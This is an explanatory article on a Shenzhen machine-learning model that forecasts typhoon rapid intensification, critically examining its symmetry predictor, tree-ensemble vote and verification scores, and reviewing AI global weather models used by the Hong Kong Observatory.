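The SHIPS Rapid Intensification Index already measured evenness by the standard deviation of cloud-top temperatures between 50 and 200 km from the centre (Kaplan, Rozoff and colleagues, 2015, *Evaluating Environmental Impacts on Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification Predictability Utilizing Statistical Models*). The Shenzhen team instead uses percentiles, in a narrower ring closer to the eyewall.

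In real time, a forecaster has only a working estimate of the storm's centre, because the best track is settled after the event. If that estimate is 20 km off, the inner edge of the ring passes within 30 km of the true centre on one side. The ring may then take in part of the warm eye, which would lower the index even though the storm had not changed. The patent application includes no test of how much such errors matter.

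### Symmetry as cause or effect

Looking at symmetry makes physical sense. *An Analog Comparison between Rapidly and Slowly Intensifying Tropical Cyclones* (Richardson, Torn and Tang, 2022) reviews modelling work in which heating strengthens a storm's rotation more when it reaches further around the centre, provided it lies at or inside the ring of strongest wind. Vertical wind shear makes the heating less symmetric by concentrating the thunderstorms on one side.

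In SIAT's *China deploys first 24-hour rapid intensification forecast model for typhoons* (2026), Li says that a typhoon's inner core typically becomes a highly symmetric ring *before* rapid intensification.

In the patent application, the team compared the index during rapid intensification with its values at other times, for western North Pacific storms from 2009 to 2021. The median and the minimum were both higher during rapid intensification. Among the rapidly intensifying storms, the index was also higher in the stronger classes. When the team divided each episode of rapid intensification into four stages, the median rose from one stage to the next.

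The team concluded from the first of these results that more symmetric storms are more likely to intensify rapidly. But the rise from stage to stage suggests that intensification itself makes the core more symmetric. If so, the index would be higher during bursts than at other times even if symmetry had no effect on intensification. Storm strength could also explain some of the difference, if storms in the middle of a burst were stronger on average than the rest.

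An index can help predict rapid intensification without causing it, just as a falling barometer helps predict a storm. An index that rises before the burst of intensification can help with the first warning, when people most need it. One that rises only during the burst can still help forecast that it will continue, but the recent change in the wind already gives forecasters much of that information.

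Richardson and colleagues ran a better test of what comes first. They paired each rapidly intensifying storm with a slowly intensifying one (a gain of 10 to 15 knots in 24 hours) that had similar starting wind speed, wind shear and maximum potential intensity. They had 88 pairs in the Atlantic and 100 in the western North Pacific. In the Pacific pairs, both groups started with average winds of 40 to 43 knots. A day later, the fast group averaged 77 knots and the slow group 54.

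Before the burst, the fast storms already had deeper, more upright circulations and were taking in more heat from the sea. The extra heat was mostly on one side at first, then spread around the storm. The authors think this spread helped thunderstorms develop on the side where shear normally suppresses them. This supports part of Li's argument, since the differences in structure appeared before the burst and starting strength can't explain them. It also suggests that the storms were still becoming symmetric when the burst began.

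Some storms begin to intensify rapidly while they are lopsided. Judt, Rios-Berrios and Bryan (2023), in *Marathon versus Sprint*, ran a 40-day global weather simulation with grid cells about 3.75 km wide. Seven of the 23 tropical cyclones it produced intensified rapidly. Three were "marathons", which began as small, symmetric storms with a clear centre and strengthened steadily into major hurricanes. The other four were "sprints", which began as large, asymmetric systems with a poorly defined centre, generally under stronger wind shear. They strengthened in short bursts and reached only category 1 or 2. In one sprint, the wind rose from 36 to 65 knots in three hours.

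Schecter (2024), in *Two Types of Transitions to Relatively Fast Spinup in Tropical Cyclone Simulations*, found a similar split in about a hundred idealised simulations. In one type, the storm first straightened up and its thunderstorms spread around the core, and only then did it speed up. In the other, it sped up while still tilted and lopsided, and straightened up as part of the process. (Schecter counts intensification as fast relative to the storm's own earlier pace, so some of these cases would not meet the usual thresholds.)

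Studies of real storms suggest the same. Callaghan (2017), in *Asymmetric Inner Core Convection Leading to Tropical Cyclone Intensification*, objects to using inner-core symmetry in infrared images as a predictor. *Development of strong asymmetric convection leading to rapid intensification of tropical cyclones* (2024) examines recent storms around the world and links their bands of strong thunderstorms to sectors where the wind turned with height in a way that favours rising air.

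Lopsidedness may even be useful information. In the idealised experiments in *Importance of Initial Vortex Wavenumber-1 Asymmetries to Tropical Cyclone Intensification* (Feng and Wu, 2025), storms began to intensify only once the lopsided part of the circulation had lined up in a particular way with the circular part. The American index uses evenness as a predictor, and Kaplan and colleagues added another that favours a lopsided pattern, with more thunderstorms ahead and to the left of the centre and fewer behind and to the right. This pattern often appears shortly before the cloud evens out, and Hurricane Wilma had it in 2005 just before intensifying at a record rate.

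The two sides can be reconciled, because many storms probably start out uneven and become more even as they strengthen, some before the burst and some during it. Yagi was still tilted by about 80 km six hours before its first burst. A model that relies heavily on evenness should therefore do better with marathons than with sprints. This is a guess, because Judt and colleagues measured asymmetry in the wind and pressure, not in cloud tops, and a storm with an uneven circulation can still have an even sheet of cloud above it.

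Such a sheet can also make a storm look as if it is strengthening when it isn't. Slocum and Knaff (2023), in *The quagmire of arrested development in tropical cyclones*, studied "central cold cover", in which a burst of thunderstorms spreads a smooth, cold, roughly symmetric canopy over the centre. Forecasters have associated this pattern with slow or stalled development since the 1980s. Hurricane Pamela had it in October 2021. Forecasters expected Pamela's wind to rise from 35 to 110 knots in 48 hours, but it never got above 65 before landfall.

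Of the 127 cases that Slocum and Knaff followed for 48 hours, 46 weakened, 13 held steady and 68 strengthened. Those that strengthened did so by about 20 knots on average, far short of rapid intensification. Statistical models' 24-hour forecasts were unusually poor for these cases, and fewer than 5% of random samples of comparable storms gave worse results. The pattern is rare, though satellite analysts recorded it at least once in 13% of storms. Slocum and Knaff did not calculate the Symmetric Ratio, but such an even canopy would presumably score high.

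The same study also partly supports Li. A day before the cold cover appeared, the storms that later weakened were more lopsided than those that later strengthened. A sequence of images may therefore be more informative than a single one. The abstract of the 2025 article mentions the Symmetric Ratio as a predictor, but not the change in that ratio.

### The other predictors

Zhang and colleagues name four key predictors. SHIPS also uses three of them: the recent change in maximum wind, vertical wind shear, and potential intensity, which is the strongest wind the sea and air could sustain. The fourth is the Symmetric Ratio. SIAT also highlights the sea-land ratio from the team's 2018 regression scheme, but the abstract does not list it among the key predictors. Neither source gives the full list of predictors.

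Kaplan and colleagues published averages for the closest American counterparts, which give an idea of how much each predictor can contribute. They come from Atlantic storms of 1995 to 2012, with 284 cases of rapid intensification (30 knots in 24 hours) and 2,710 others:

| Shenzhen predictor | American counterpart | Rapid cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent change in wind | Change over the past 12 hours | +4.5 m/s | +1.4 m/s |
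| Wind shear | Shear over the next 24 hours | 5.2 m/s | 8.1 m/s |
| Potential intensity | Room left to strengthen | 41.0 m/s | 37.3 m/s |
| Symmetric Ratio | Standard deviation of cloud-top temperature, 50–200 km | 13.5°C | 17.1°C |

All four differences go in the expected direction, but they are small compared with the variation between storms. Average cloud-top unevenness differs by 3.6 degrees between the two groups, while cases within each group typically lie 6 or 7 degrees from the group's average. No cut-off on any one predictor could separate the groups cleanly, so a useful forecast has to combine the predictors.

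The Shenzhen team trained its classifiers on best tracks and reanalyses (reconstructions of past weather) from 2005 to 2020. For forecasts, it used storm positions and winds available in real time, along with surrounding conditions from GFS, the US global model. The model covers the western North Pacific and the North Atlantic and forecasts 12 and 24 hours ahead. In the patent application, the team explains that 24 hours alone is not enough because the 24-hour threshold tends to pick out storms with winds below 33 m/s. Stronger storms may not keep a stable ring of maximum wind through a full day of rapid strengthening.

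Some details of the satellite data are unclear. The satellite sample in the patent application starts in 2009, four years after the training data does. Fengyun-2 satellites sit over the Asian side of the globe and can't observe Atlantic hurricanes, so the Atlantic forecasts must use another source. The abstract doesn't identify that source or give the value, if any, that replaces 105 for the Atlantic.

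### Four kinds of tree

The four classifiers are a decision tree, a random forest, AdaBoost and LightGBM. All four use decision trees and learn from past cases labelled "rapid intensification" or "not".

To build a decision tree, the training program tries every predictor with many cut-offs and keeps the yes-or-no question that best separates rapid cases from the rest. A common measure is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of rapid cases in a group. It is 0 when all the cases are alike and highest when they are split evenly. For example, a group of 1,000 invented cases, 75 of them rapid, has an impurity of 0.139. If 300 of these cases have a Symmetric Ratio above 0.7, and 60 of those 300 are rapid, against 15 of the other 700, splitting the cases at 0.7 lowers the average impurity, weighted by group size, to 0.125. The program then splits each group again. If 80 of the 300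 cases have shear below 5 m/s, and 44 of those 80 are rapid, the tree will classify symmetric storms in weak shear as rapid. For less symmetric storms, the program can use a different cut-off for shear or ignore it.

Single decision trees are unstable. Removing a few storms from the training data can change a tree's first question, and therefore all the questions below it. A tree with enough questions can also memorise its training cases, including their quirks. A random forest deals with both problems by growing hundreds of trees and combining their predictions. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the cases, drawn with repeats, which on average includes about 63% of the originals. At each split, the program can choose only from a few randomly selected predictors. The trees therefore make different mistakes, many of which cancel out. The samples are less varied than they look, because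 two cases six hours apart in the same typhoon are nearly identical.

AdaBoost, short for adaptive boosting, grows small trees one after another, often with a single question each. After each tree, the program increases the weight of the cases it got wrong, so that the next tree concentrates on them. Each tree also gets a weight in the final sum:

α = ½ ln((1 − e) / e)

where e is the tree's weighted error rate. A tree that is wrong 30% of the time gets a weight of 0.42, and one that is wrong 45% of the time gets 0.10. After the 30% tree, each case it got wrong counts 2.3 times as much, relative to the cases it got right. This can help with rapid intensification, because the missed bursts gain weight until some tree catches them. The drawback is that wrongly labelled cases gain weight too. A storm that really gained 14 m/s but has a best-track gain of 15 will look like a hard case, and the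 later trees will try to explain it.

LightGBM, an open-source program from Microsoft, fits each new tree to the remaining errors, as XGBoost does. Suppose the trees so far give two storms a 10% chance of rapid intensification, and only the first one intensifies. The errors are 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the first storm and 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 for the second. The next tree fits these errors, and the program adds a fraction of its output to the forecast. LightGBM saves time by grouping the values of each predictor into bins, so it has fewer cut-offs to try. It also always makes the split that reduces the error most, wherever that is in the tree. This is efficient on large data sets, but on small ones it can produce long branches that fit only a few storms, so users normally limit the number of branches.

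The performance of these methods depends on such settings and on how developers handle the shortage of rapid intensification cases. NOAA's team, for example, added artificial cases. The abstract of the 2025 article doesn't include the settings or the approach to the shortage.

### The vote

According to SIAT, the system forecasts rapid intensification when more than half of its four sub-models (at least three) predict it.

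With an even number of voters, the treatment of ties makes a real difference. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases, 75 of them rapid:

| Votes needed | Hits | Misses | False alarms | POD | FAR | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 53 | 22 | 82 | 71% | 61% | 34% |
| At least 2 | 42 | 33 | 42 | 56% | 50% | 36% |
| At least 3 (the Shenzhen rule) | 33 | 42 | 20 | 44% | 38% | 35% |
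| All 4 | 21 | 54 | 8 | 28% | 28% | 25% |

Each extra vote required removes false alarms but also loses hits. Requiring three votes instead of two avoids 22 false alarms here but misses nine more events. The CSI hardly changes, so the choice depends on which error does more harm, and a city with a typhoon 300 km offshore may well prefer the two-vote rule. Mercer and Grimes faced the same choice with their 41 classifiers.

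A yes-or-no answer also does not show how close the vote was. Two out of four votes is not enough to produce an alarm, but it would still be a useful hint to a forecaster. SIAT does not say whether forecasters see the count.

How much the vote helps depends on how often the models make the same errors. Suppose each of the four models catches half of the rapid cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If their errors were independent, the three-vote rule would catch 31% of the rapid cases, or about 23 of the 75, and would produce less than one false alarm on average. If the four always agreed, the vote would change nothing, and the system would produce about 46 false alarms, as each model would alone.

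The Shenzhen model must lie somewhere in between, and its four members probably agree often. All are tree-based, and if the team trained them on the same storms and predictors, as the abstract suggests, they also share any gaps in the data. All four could miss rapid intensification in a sprint-like storm with a ragged core and strong shear, or wrongly forecast it for a storm with a smooth, cold canopy. They do learn differently, since a forest mainly averages out the instability of single trees, while the two boosting methods work on the cases that earlier trees got wrong. But the lone decision tree adds little variety, because a forest is made of such trees, and its vote counts as much as the whole forest's.

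Using more varied methods could make the errors more varied. Kaplan and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three quite different methods: linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression and a Bayesian classifier, which estimates how typical each predictor's value is of rapid intensification and of other cases. The three methods also used partly different predictors. In reruns of the 2004 to 2013 seasons, the average generally had more skill than any single method in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific.

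## What the 2025 tests found

Zhang and colleagues published their results in *Weather and Climate Extremes*, online in April 2025 and in the June issue. They trained the four classifiers on data from 2005 to 2020 and validated them on data from 2021 and 2022. Validation usually means trying different settings on cases outside the training data and keeping the ones that work best. The team then tested forecasts for 2016 to 2023, using the kind of data a forecaster has at the time. Storm positions and winds came from the Automated Tropical Cyclone Forecasting system, in which American forecasters record storms as they happen. Surrounding conditions came from GFS.

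Real-time data make a test harder and more realistic. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecast Verification Report*, the US National Hurricane Center's review of its 2025 season, that even a very simple track model makes much smaller errors with best tracks than with the estimates available at the time. The Symmetric Ratio also depends on where forecasters place the storm's centre, so a test with real-time positions includes some of that error. The POD of mainland China's XGBoost model fell by seven points when it used weather forecasts instead of analyses, and the Shenzhen scores presumably include a similar loss.

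### The 24-hour scores

The abstract gives the POD and FAR for forecasts 24 hours ahead. The other columns follow from those two by arithmetic, for every 100 rapid intensification events:

| Forecast | Basin and years | POD | FAR | Caught | Missed | False alarms | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen model | North Atlantic, 2016–2020 | 27% | 18% | 27 | 73 | 6 | 25% |
| Best deterministic model | North Atlantic, 2016–2020 | 21% | 50% | 21 | 79 | 21 | 17% |
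| Shenzhen model | North Atlantic, 2021–2023 | 24% | 33% | 24 | 76 | 12 | 21% |
| Shenzhen model | Western North Pacific, 2021–2023 | 41% | 45% | 41 | 59 | 34 | 31% |

A deterministic model forecasts a single wind speed, not a probability. In the top row, the 27 hits are 82% of all alarms, so there were 27/0.82 = 32.9 alarms, 5.9 of them false. With 73 misses, the CSI is 27/(27 + 73 + 5.9), or 25%.

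The abstract expands FAR as "false alarm rate", but the figures make sense only as the false alarm ratio. If the 45% for the western North Pacific were a rate, the model would have wrongly flagged nearly half of the periods without rapid intensification.

In the Atlantic, the Shenzhen model outperformed its rival on both scores, and most of the improvement was in false alarms. It still missed nearly three in four events. In the western North Pacific, it gave about 75 alarms per 100 events, compared with 33 in the Atlantic in 2016–2020.

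The abstract doesn't give the number of events. *Operational Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification at the National Hurricane Center*, the American review by DeMaria and colleagues, counts about 25 Atlantic cases a year for 2016–2020, or 124 in all. If the Shenzhen team's sample was about the same size, its model had about 33 hits and 7 false alarms. A competing model with a POD of 21% and a FAR of 50% would have had 26 hits and 26 false alarms on the same sample.

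With so few alarms, the model's 18% is compatible with a long-run FAR of about 9% to 32%, and the rival's 50% with about 37% to 63%. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the model's lead in false alarms. Its lead in detection is only about seven events, which luck could easily explain. The real uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest, because successive cases from one storm tend to succeed or fail together.

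### The overlap between training and test years

The headline comparison covers 2016–2020, which falls entirely within the training period. The abstract describes the tests as independent but does not mention a separate version of the model trained without those years. If there wasn't one, the classifiers had already been trained on the outcomes of the storms in the test. A storm's real-time wind history is usually close to its best track, so a random forest could in effect match a 2017 hurricane to its own training record and output the outcome recorded there.

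The overlap probably helped the model less than it could have, because the test data came from different sources than the training data and the forecast conditions differed from the reanalysed ones. A forest that recognised most of its training storms would also catch far more than 27% of the events. The overlap may still have given the model some advantage, but the abstract doesn't include enough information to measure it.

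The later Atlantic scores are consistent with that possibility. The probability of detection (POD) fell from 27% to 24%, and false alarms per 100 events doubled from 6 to 12. But the sample is small, so the increase in false alarms could also be chance. At 20 to 25 events a year, the model would have had about 17 hits and 8 false alarms in 2021–2023. Three fewer false alarms would have lowered the false alarm ratio (FAR) from about a third to under a quarter.

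Two of those three later years, 2021 and 2022, are the validation years. If the team used them to choose the settings, their scores are probably slightly inflated too. That would be a much milder problem than training on them, since choosing among a few settings gives a model little chance to memorise storms.

Only 2023 lies outside both periods, and the abstract has no separate score for it. According to NOAA, that year's Atlantic cases came from three storms, Franklin, Idalia and Lee. Regional numerical models were consistently accurate for Idalia, so a good score on that storm would not distinguish the Shenzhen model from them.

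Developers of some American tools tested them on years they hadn't used in development. Knaff, Sampson and colleagues (2023), in *A Rapid Intensification Deterministic Ensemble (RIDE)*, fitted their method to storms from 2018 to 2020 and tested it on storms from 2021. Its probabilities were generally too high for the development years, but its 24-hour probabilities were slightly too low for 2021.

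RIDE also failed to give any alarms in 2021 for gains of 20 knots in 12 hours. It issues an alarm when the probability of rapid intensification reaches 40%, and its probabilities for such gains never exceeded 28% that year. Rapid intensification over 12 hours is rarer than over 24 hours. In DeMaria and colleagues' Atlantic record for 1989–2019, a gain of 20 knots occurred in 4.9% of 12-hour periods and a gain of 30 knots in 6.8% of 24-hour periods. The Shenzhen model also forecasts 12 hours ahead, but the abstract gives no scores for those forecasts.

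### The choice of rival

The abstract does not name the "best deterministic model". The model's scores match those for HMON, a US regional hurricane model, in DeMaria and colleagues' review, so the Shenzhen team apparently took them from there. HMON entered service in 2017, so its scores cover four seasons rather than five. The reviewers also had to use partly preliminary best tracks for 2020, so the two models were probably not tested on quite the same cases. The National Hurricane Center compares models only on identical sets of forecast times, because an easier set of storms can make a model look better than it is.

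HMON was a reasonable opponent all the same. Here are the scores of several others for the Atlantic in 2016–2020, with the CSI again worked out from POD and FAR:

| Forecast | POD | FAR | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen model | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| HMON | 21% | 50% | 17% |
| National Hurricane Center's official forecast | 14% | 32% | 13% |
| HWRF | 10% | 50% | 9% |
| HCCA (weighted average of several models) | 9% | 21% | 9% |

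The Shenzhen team compared its model with HMON, which had the highest CSI of the American forecasts in the table. Against the official forecast, the model's lead would have been bigger, with nearly twice the POD and CSI.

But all of these competing methods forecast wind speed, which discourages extreme forecasts, while the Shenzhen model gives only a yes-or-no forecast. It is better compared with tools built for the same question, such as the SHIPS Rapid Intensification Index and DTOPS, which give probabilities. DeMaria and colleagues scored those tools by the Brier skill score, so their review has no POD or FAR to compare with the Shenzhen figures.

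A rough comparison is still possible if "yes" counts as a probability of 100% and "no" as 0%. Each miss and each false alarm then adds 1 to the sum of squared errors, and the score becomes

Brier skill score = 1 − (misses + false alarms) / (events × (1 − share of cases that are events))

About 7.1% of the Atlantic cases in 2016–2020 were rapid intensification, which gives the Shenzhen model a score of 1 − (73 + 6)/(100 × 0.929), or 0.15. HMON's score was −0.08 and the official forecast's was about 0. The SHIPS index, which the National Hurricane Center already had, scored between 0.15 and 0.20 in the Atlantic from 2016 on. By this measure, the Shenzhen model was clearly better than HMON but no better than SHIPS.

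The conversion puts the Shenzhen model at a disadvantage, because a forecast made with 60% confidence is scored as if it were 100% and so loses much more when the event doesn't happen. Probabilities from the same four classifiers might have scored higher. The SHIPS index, however, was scored on real-time forecasts, with no overlap with later training data. The Shenzhen model's result would be only about 0.05 if it were calculated from its 2021–2023 Atlantic scores with the same share of events.

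A direct comparison would be easy to set up, since forecasters can use a cut-off to turn a probability into a yes-or-no forecast. Kaplan, DeMaria and colleagues did this in *Statistical Modeling of Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification* (2025), using a 40% cut-off for the Atlantic seasons of 2020 to 2024, and plotted the results alongside the official forecast. Their best tool, which averages DTOPS with a group of SHIPS-based probabilities, went into service before the 2024 season.

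Timing could also skew the comparison. A numerical model's full run finishes too late to inform the intended forecast, so DeMaria and colleagues scored HMON on the previous run, shifted to fit the storm's current position and strength. GFS runs also finish too late. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the run starting from 12:00 UTC is not ready until about 16:00, an hour after the centre has issued its forecast. The Shenzhen abstract does not specify which GFS run the team used. If it was the run from the same hour, the Shenzhen model used more recent data than HMON, and a forecaster would have had to wait about four hours for its forecast.

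Moskaitis and colleagues found that regional models have improved since 2020. For storms that intensified rapidly in 2023–2025, the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts also had a higher POD and CSI than the models its forecasters consulted. Beating the best model of 2016–2020 is therefore weak evidence that the AI model leads in 2026.

Comparisons with newer research models are also unfair if those models use better data. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) combined a neural network with a simple physical model of a storm in *FAST-ML*. On Atlantic storms, the combination nearly halved the physical model's false alarm ratio without losing skill at detecting events. But it used reanalysed conditions, which forecasters don't have in advance.

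### The western North Pacific

Hong Kong's typhoons form in the western North Pacific, including the South China Sea, so the scores that matter most to the city are the 41% and 45% for that basin. Overall, the model did better there than in the Atlantic, with a CSI of 31% against 21% for the same years. The abstract gives no benchmark for the western North Pacific scores. Its headline result may be for the Atlantic because a published benchmark existed there.

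The American models ranked differently in the two oceans. HMON had the highest POD among them in the Atlantic, but it predicted only 16% of events in the eastern North Pacific. HCCA led there with 31%, although it predicted only 9% in the Atlantic.

The closest yardstick comes from the US military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center. Sampson, Knaff and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic Rapid Intensity Forecast Guidance*, tested its tools on 127 cases from 2021 and 2022, years that they had kept out of the development data. They used the US threshold of 30 knots in 24 hours. The last two columns follow from the published scores:

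| Forecast | POD | FAR | False alarms per 100 events | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen model, 2021–2023 | 41% | 45% | 34 | 31% |
| Joint Typhoon Warning Center's official forecast | 23% | 50% | 23 | 19% |
| HWRF | 28% | 62% | 45 | 19% |
| RIDE | 23% | 46% | 20 | 19% |
| RIPA (a statistical index similar to the SHIPS one) | 45% | 63% | 78 | 25% |
| DTOP (DTOPS adapted to these seas) | 54% | 58% | 75 | 31% |
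| RICN (average of at least two of six specialised tools) | 57% | 61% | 90 | 30% |

The Shenzhen model's CSI is well above that of the official forecast and level with the best of the specialised tools. The comparison is only approximate, because the American sample also includes the north Indian Ocean and the Southern Hemisphere and leaves out 2023, but it is more relevant to Hong Kong than the comparison with HMON.

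The tools have similar CSIs but different rates of misses and false alarms. For every 100 events, DTOP catches about 13 more than the Shenzhen model but raises about 41 more false alarms. DTOP would be the better choice for anyone who considers a missed event more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. The Shenzhen model might be better for a port that loses a day's work with every unnecessary closure.

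Sampson and colleagues prefer the Peirce score, which is POD minus the false alarm *rate*. It strongly rewards detection when events are rare, because even many false alarms are then a small share of the quiet periods. RICN scores 0.50 and DTOP 0.48. If events were as common in the Shenzhen sample as in the American one, the Shenzhen model would score 0.38, still above the official forecast's 0.21 but no longer level with RICN and DTOP.

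The abstract also doesn't identify the agency whose best track was used to determine which western Pacific storms had intensified rapidly. American and mainland Chinese agencies can disagree about the same storm, so the same forecasts can score more or fewer hits depending on the data used. This choice had mattered in earlier work by Li Qinglan's team, whose boosted trees reduced the average error more than twice as much on the Shanghai data as on the American data.

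The scores cover the whole basin, most of which is open ocean far from Hong Kong. The model could be more or less accurate for storms close to land. The sea-land ratio should help with them, but the abstract has no separate figures for the South China Sea or for storms near a coast. The tests also don't include Yagi's intensification in September 2024, which came after the test period ended.

A POD of 41% also doesn't show what share of bursts got a timely warning, because forecasters normally issue a forecast every six hours and one long burst can count as several events. If a storm gains 45 knots at a steady pace over 36 hours, the 24-hour periods starting at hours 0, 6 and 12 each contain a gain of 30 knots. A model that catches only the first period scores one hit out of three, the same as a model that catches only the third. Catching the first is far more useful for an evacuation, because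 by the start of the third the storm has already been strengthening rapidly for 12 hours.

One of the model's key predictors is the recent change in wind, which is largest once a burst is under way, so the model is probably better at forecasting that a burst will continue than that one will begin. Separate scores for the first forecast of each burst would show whether this is true, but the abstract doesn't include any.

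## Global AI weather models at the Hong Kong Observatory

The Shenzhen model forecasts only rapid intensification, for one storm at a time. Since 2023, the Observatory's forecasters have also had AI models that forecast the weather worldwide up to 15 days ahead. A typhoon appears in these forecasts as an area of low pressure with winds circling it, and forecasters can read its track and strength from the map.

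### How a global AI model makes a forecast

Like a numerical model, a global AI model forecasts the atmosphere on a grid in short time steps. It computes each step with a neural network that has learned from past weather what usually comes next, rather than by solving the equations of physics.

The network learns from a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather at every grid point, including places where nobody measured it. A weather centre produces one by running a numerical model over decades of old observations. Leung and Ho (2024), in *Weather Forecast Based on Artificial Intelligence*, say current models train on around 40 years of global data, or about 25 trillion data points. The models usually train on ERA5, a reanalysis from ECMWF.

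FuXi, which Fudan University in Shanghai developed, shows the scale of the task. According to *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026), it forecasts five quantities at 13 heights (temperature, humidity, two components of the wind and the height of each pressure level) and another five at the surface, including pressure and rainfall. That makes 70 numbers at each grid point. The points are a quarter of a degree apart, so there are just over a million of them, and one snapshot of the atmosphere contains about 73 million numbers. A forecast then goes like this:

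1. Take two snapshots six hours apart, the current one and the one before it.
2. Run them through the network, which produces the snapshot for six hours later.
3. Use that new snapshot and the current one as the next input.
4. Repeat until there are 60 new snapshots, which cover 15 days.

In training, a program compares the network's output with the reanalysis for the same moment and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Training takes a great deal of computing, but the trained network then produces a forecast much faster than a numerical model does. In daily use, the forecast normally starts from a numerical centre's estimate of the current weather, so those centres are still needed.

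### The models on the Earth Weather portal

The Observatory started with Huawei's Pangu-Weather, running it on a trial basis from mid-2023. That October it put Pangu's maps on Earth Weather, its public portal for computer forecasts, according to the Hong Kong Observatory's *Extension of Computer Model Forecasts to 15 Days* (2023). In an example published with the announcement, ECMWF's numerical model forecast nine days ahead that a tropical cyclone would affect the northern South China Sea on 1 October, while Pangu forecast no low pressure there.

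The Hong Kong Observatory later added three more AI models, all with rainfall forecasts too. It added FuXi in May 2024 (Hong Kong Observatory, *Addition of “Fuxi” AI Model Forecast Products on the “Earth Weather” Webpage*, 2024). That December, it added ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, along with maps for higher levels of the atmosphere (Hong Kong Observatory, *More AI forecast model products and upper-air weather forecasts*, 2024). It added FengWu, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, in June 2025 (Hong Kong Observatory, *More computer model forecast products available on “Earth Weather”*, 2025).

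The Observatory's version of FengWu is probably the higher-resolution FengWu-GHR. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence Models in Weather Forecasting* (Lai, 2025) cites the FengWu-GHR paper when listing the models that the Observatory runs. The Shanghai laboratory, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and others launched FengWu-GHR in 2024. The Star reports that it extended the useful forecast range by 12 hours, to 11.25 days.

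People can now see forecasts of a possible typhoon on their phones before the Observatory has issued a warning. On 6 September 2026, The News International's *AI model flags possible cyclone near Hong Kong* (2026) reported that FengWu had forecast a tropical cyclone passing within 400 km of the city by the following Saturday. The Observatory was watching the same area of low pressure but had issued no cyclone warning.

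Readers can easily read too much into such maps. In late May 2026, according to The Standard, the three Chinese models forecast three different tracks for a storm that had not yet formed. FuXi's track entered the South China Sea and came within 400 km of Hong Kong. FengWu's ran from near Guam to the waters east of Japan, and Pangu's ran past eastern Taiwan towards Kagoshima. The storm was probably Typhoon Jangmi, which hit Japan on 3 June, so FuXi's forecast was probably wrong to take it into the South China Sea.

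### Track errors

Lai reports, however, that the AI models' average track errors were generally smaller than those of the numerical models, from the first forecast day to the last. The Observatory found this when it checked 2024 forecasts for the western North Pacific and the South China Sea.

The errors were still large on the fifth day, at 300 to 400 km. A five-day forecast with a typical error therefore can't distinguish a direct hit on Hong Kong from a pass like Yagi's, about 330 km to the south.

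According to Choy et al., 2025 was the first year the Observatory used global AI models operationally for tropical cyclones, after earlier trials. That season the AI models again had smaller track errors than the numerical models chosen for comparison. Their forecasts also converged on the actual track earlier and changed less from one run to the next. Forecasts that change less are easier for ports and schools to plan around. Choy et al. caution that their results cover only one season, a regional subset of storms and a selection of models.

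AI models have also done well at forecasting whether a storm will form. Ho, Leung and colleagues (2026) found that the models were generally better at this than ECMWF's numerical model in the western North Pacific in 2024.

Some individual forecasts have been far better than the averages. Tuoi Tre News' *China bets on AI weather forecasting as extreme weather intensifies* (2026), a Reuters report, cites Sun Zhi of Techwind, which handles FengWu's industrial applications. Sun said that FengWu forecast Typhoon Dolphin's landfall in mainland China in August 2026 to within 30 minutes and 30 km, five days ahead. An error of 30 km is about a tenth of the average the Observatory found for 2024. But this is one storm, chosen by a company with a product to promote, so the Observatory's averages are a better guide to the next typhoon. Sun was less positive about intensity, where AI models still lag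 behind conventional forecasts.

### Why the winds come out too weak

The Observatory's figures for 2024 agree with Sun. The AI models generally had larger intensity errors than the numerical models, and Lai notes that they tend to underestimate mature storms in particular.

Global AI weather models make typhoons too weak largely because of their training data. The data is on a quarter-degree grid, whose boxes near Hong Kong measure about 26 by 28 km. Suppose half of one box lies in a typhoon's eyewall, with winds of 60 m/s, and the other half lies outside it, with winds of 30 m/s. The box has only one value for the wind, and if that is the average, it is 45 m/s, so the 60 m/s wind is missing from the data. Even a network that reproduced this data perfectly would make typhoons too weak.

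This smoothing has little effect on the track forecast, because the large weather systems that steer a typhoon cover many grid boxes and a smoothed typhoon's centre is still in roughly the right place.

Numerical models can use finer grids because they don't need 40 years of data at the same resolution. ECMWF's numerical ensemble runs on a 9 km grid with 137 levels, according to *A Synergistic Approach* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026, a different group from Li Qinglan's). FuXi has 13 levels, and each of its grid boxes covers about the same area as nine of the ensemble's.

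The way developers train a network can further weaken the peak winds it forecasts. Li and colleagues suspect this happens in FuXi, which they write is trained to minimise the mean squared error. In an invented example, the eyewall is equally likely to be over either of two neighbouring boxes, and the wind is 60 m/s in the box with the eyewall and 20 m/s in the other. A forecast that picks one box has no error half the time and a total squared error of 40² + 40² = 3,200 the other half, or 1,600 on average. A forecast of 40 m/s in both boxes always has a total squared error of 20² + 20² = 800, half that average, although it contains no eyewall. SHIPS missed rapid intensification for much the same reason.

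Violent storms are also rare in the training data. Leung and Ho point out that record-breaking weather is by definition missing from it, and that the models' ability to forecast such extremes still needs checking.

Additional training on finer data has not removed the weak bias so far. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined three newer global models: GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN. Developers had fine-tuned the operational ones on the starting fields of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts, but the spread of storm intensities in their forecasts stayed close to that in ERA5. The fine-tuning did have an effect, because the models reproduced the finer data's relationship between wind and pressure after the study adjusted for overall differences in strength. They had apparently learned the characteristics of strong typhoons but still forecast too few of them.

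In the same study, however, the operational models outperformed ECMWF's numerical ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole, as measured by a standard score for probability forecasts.

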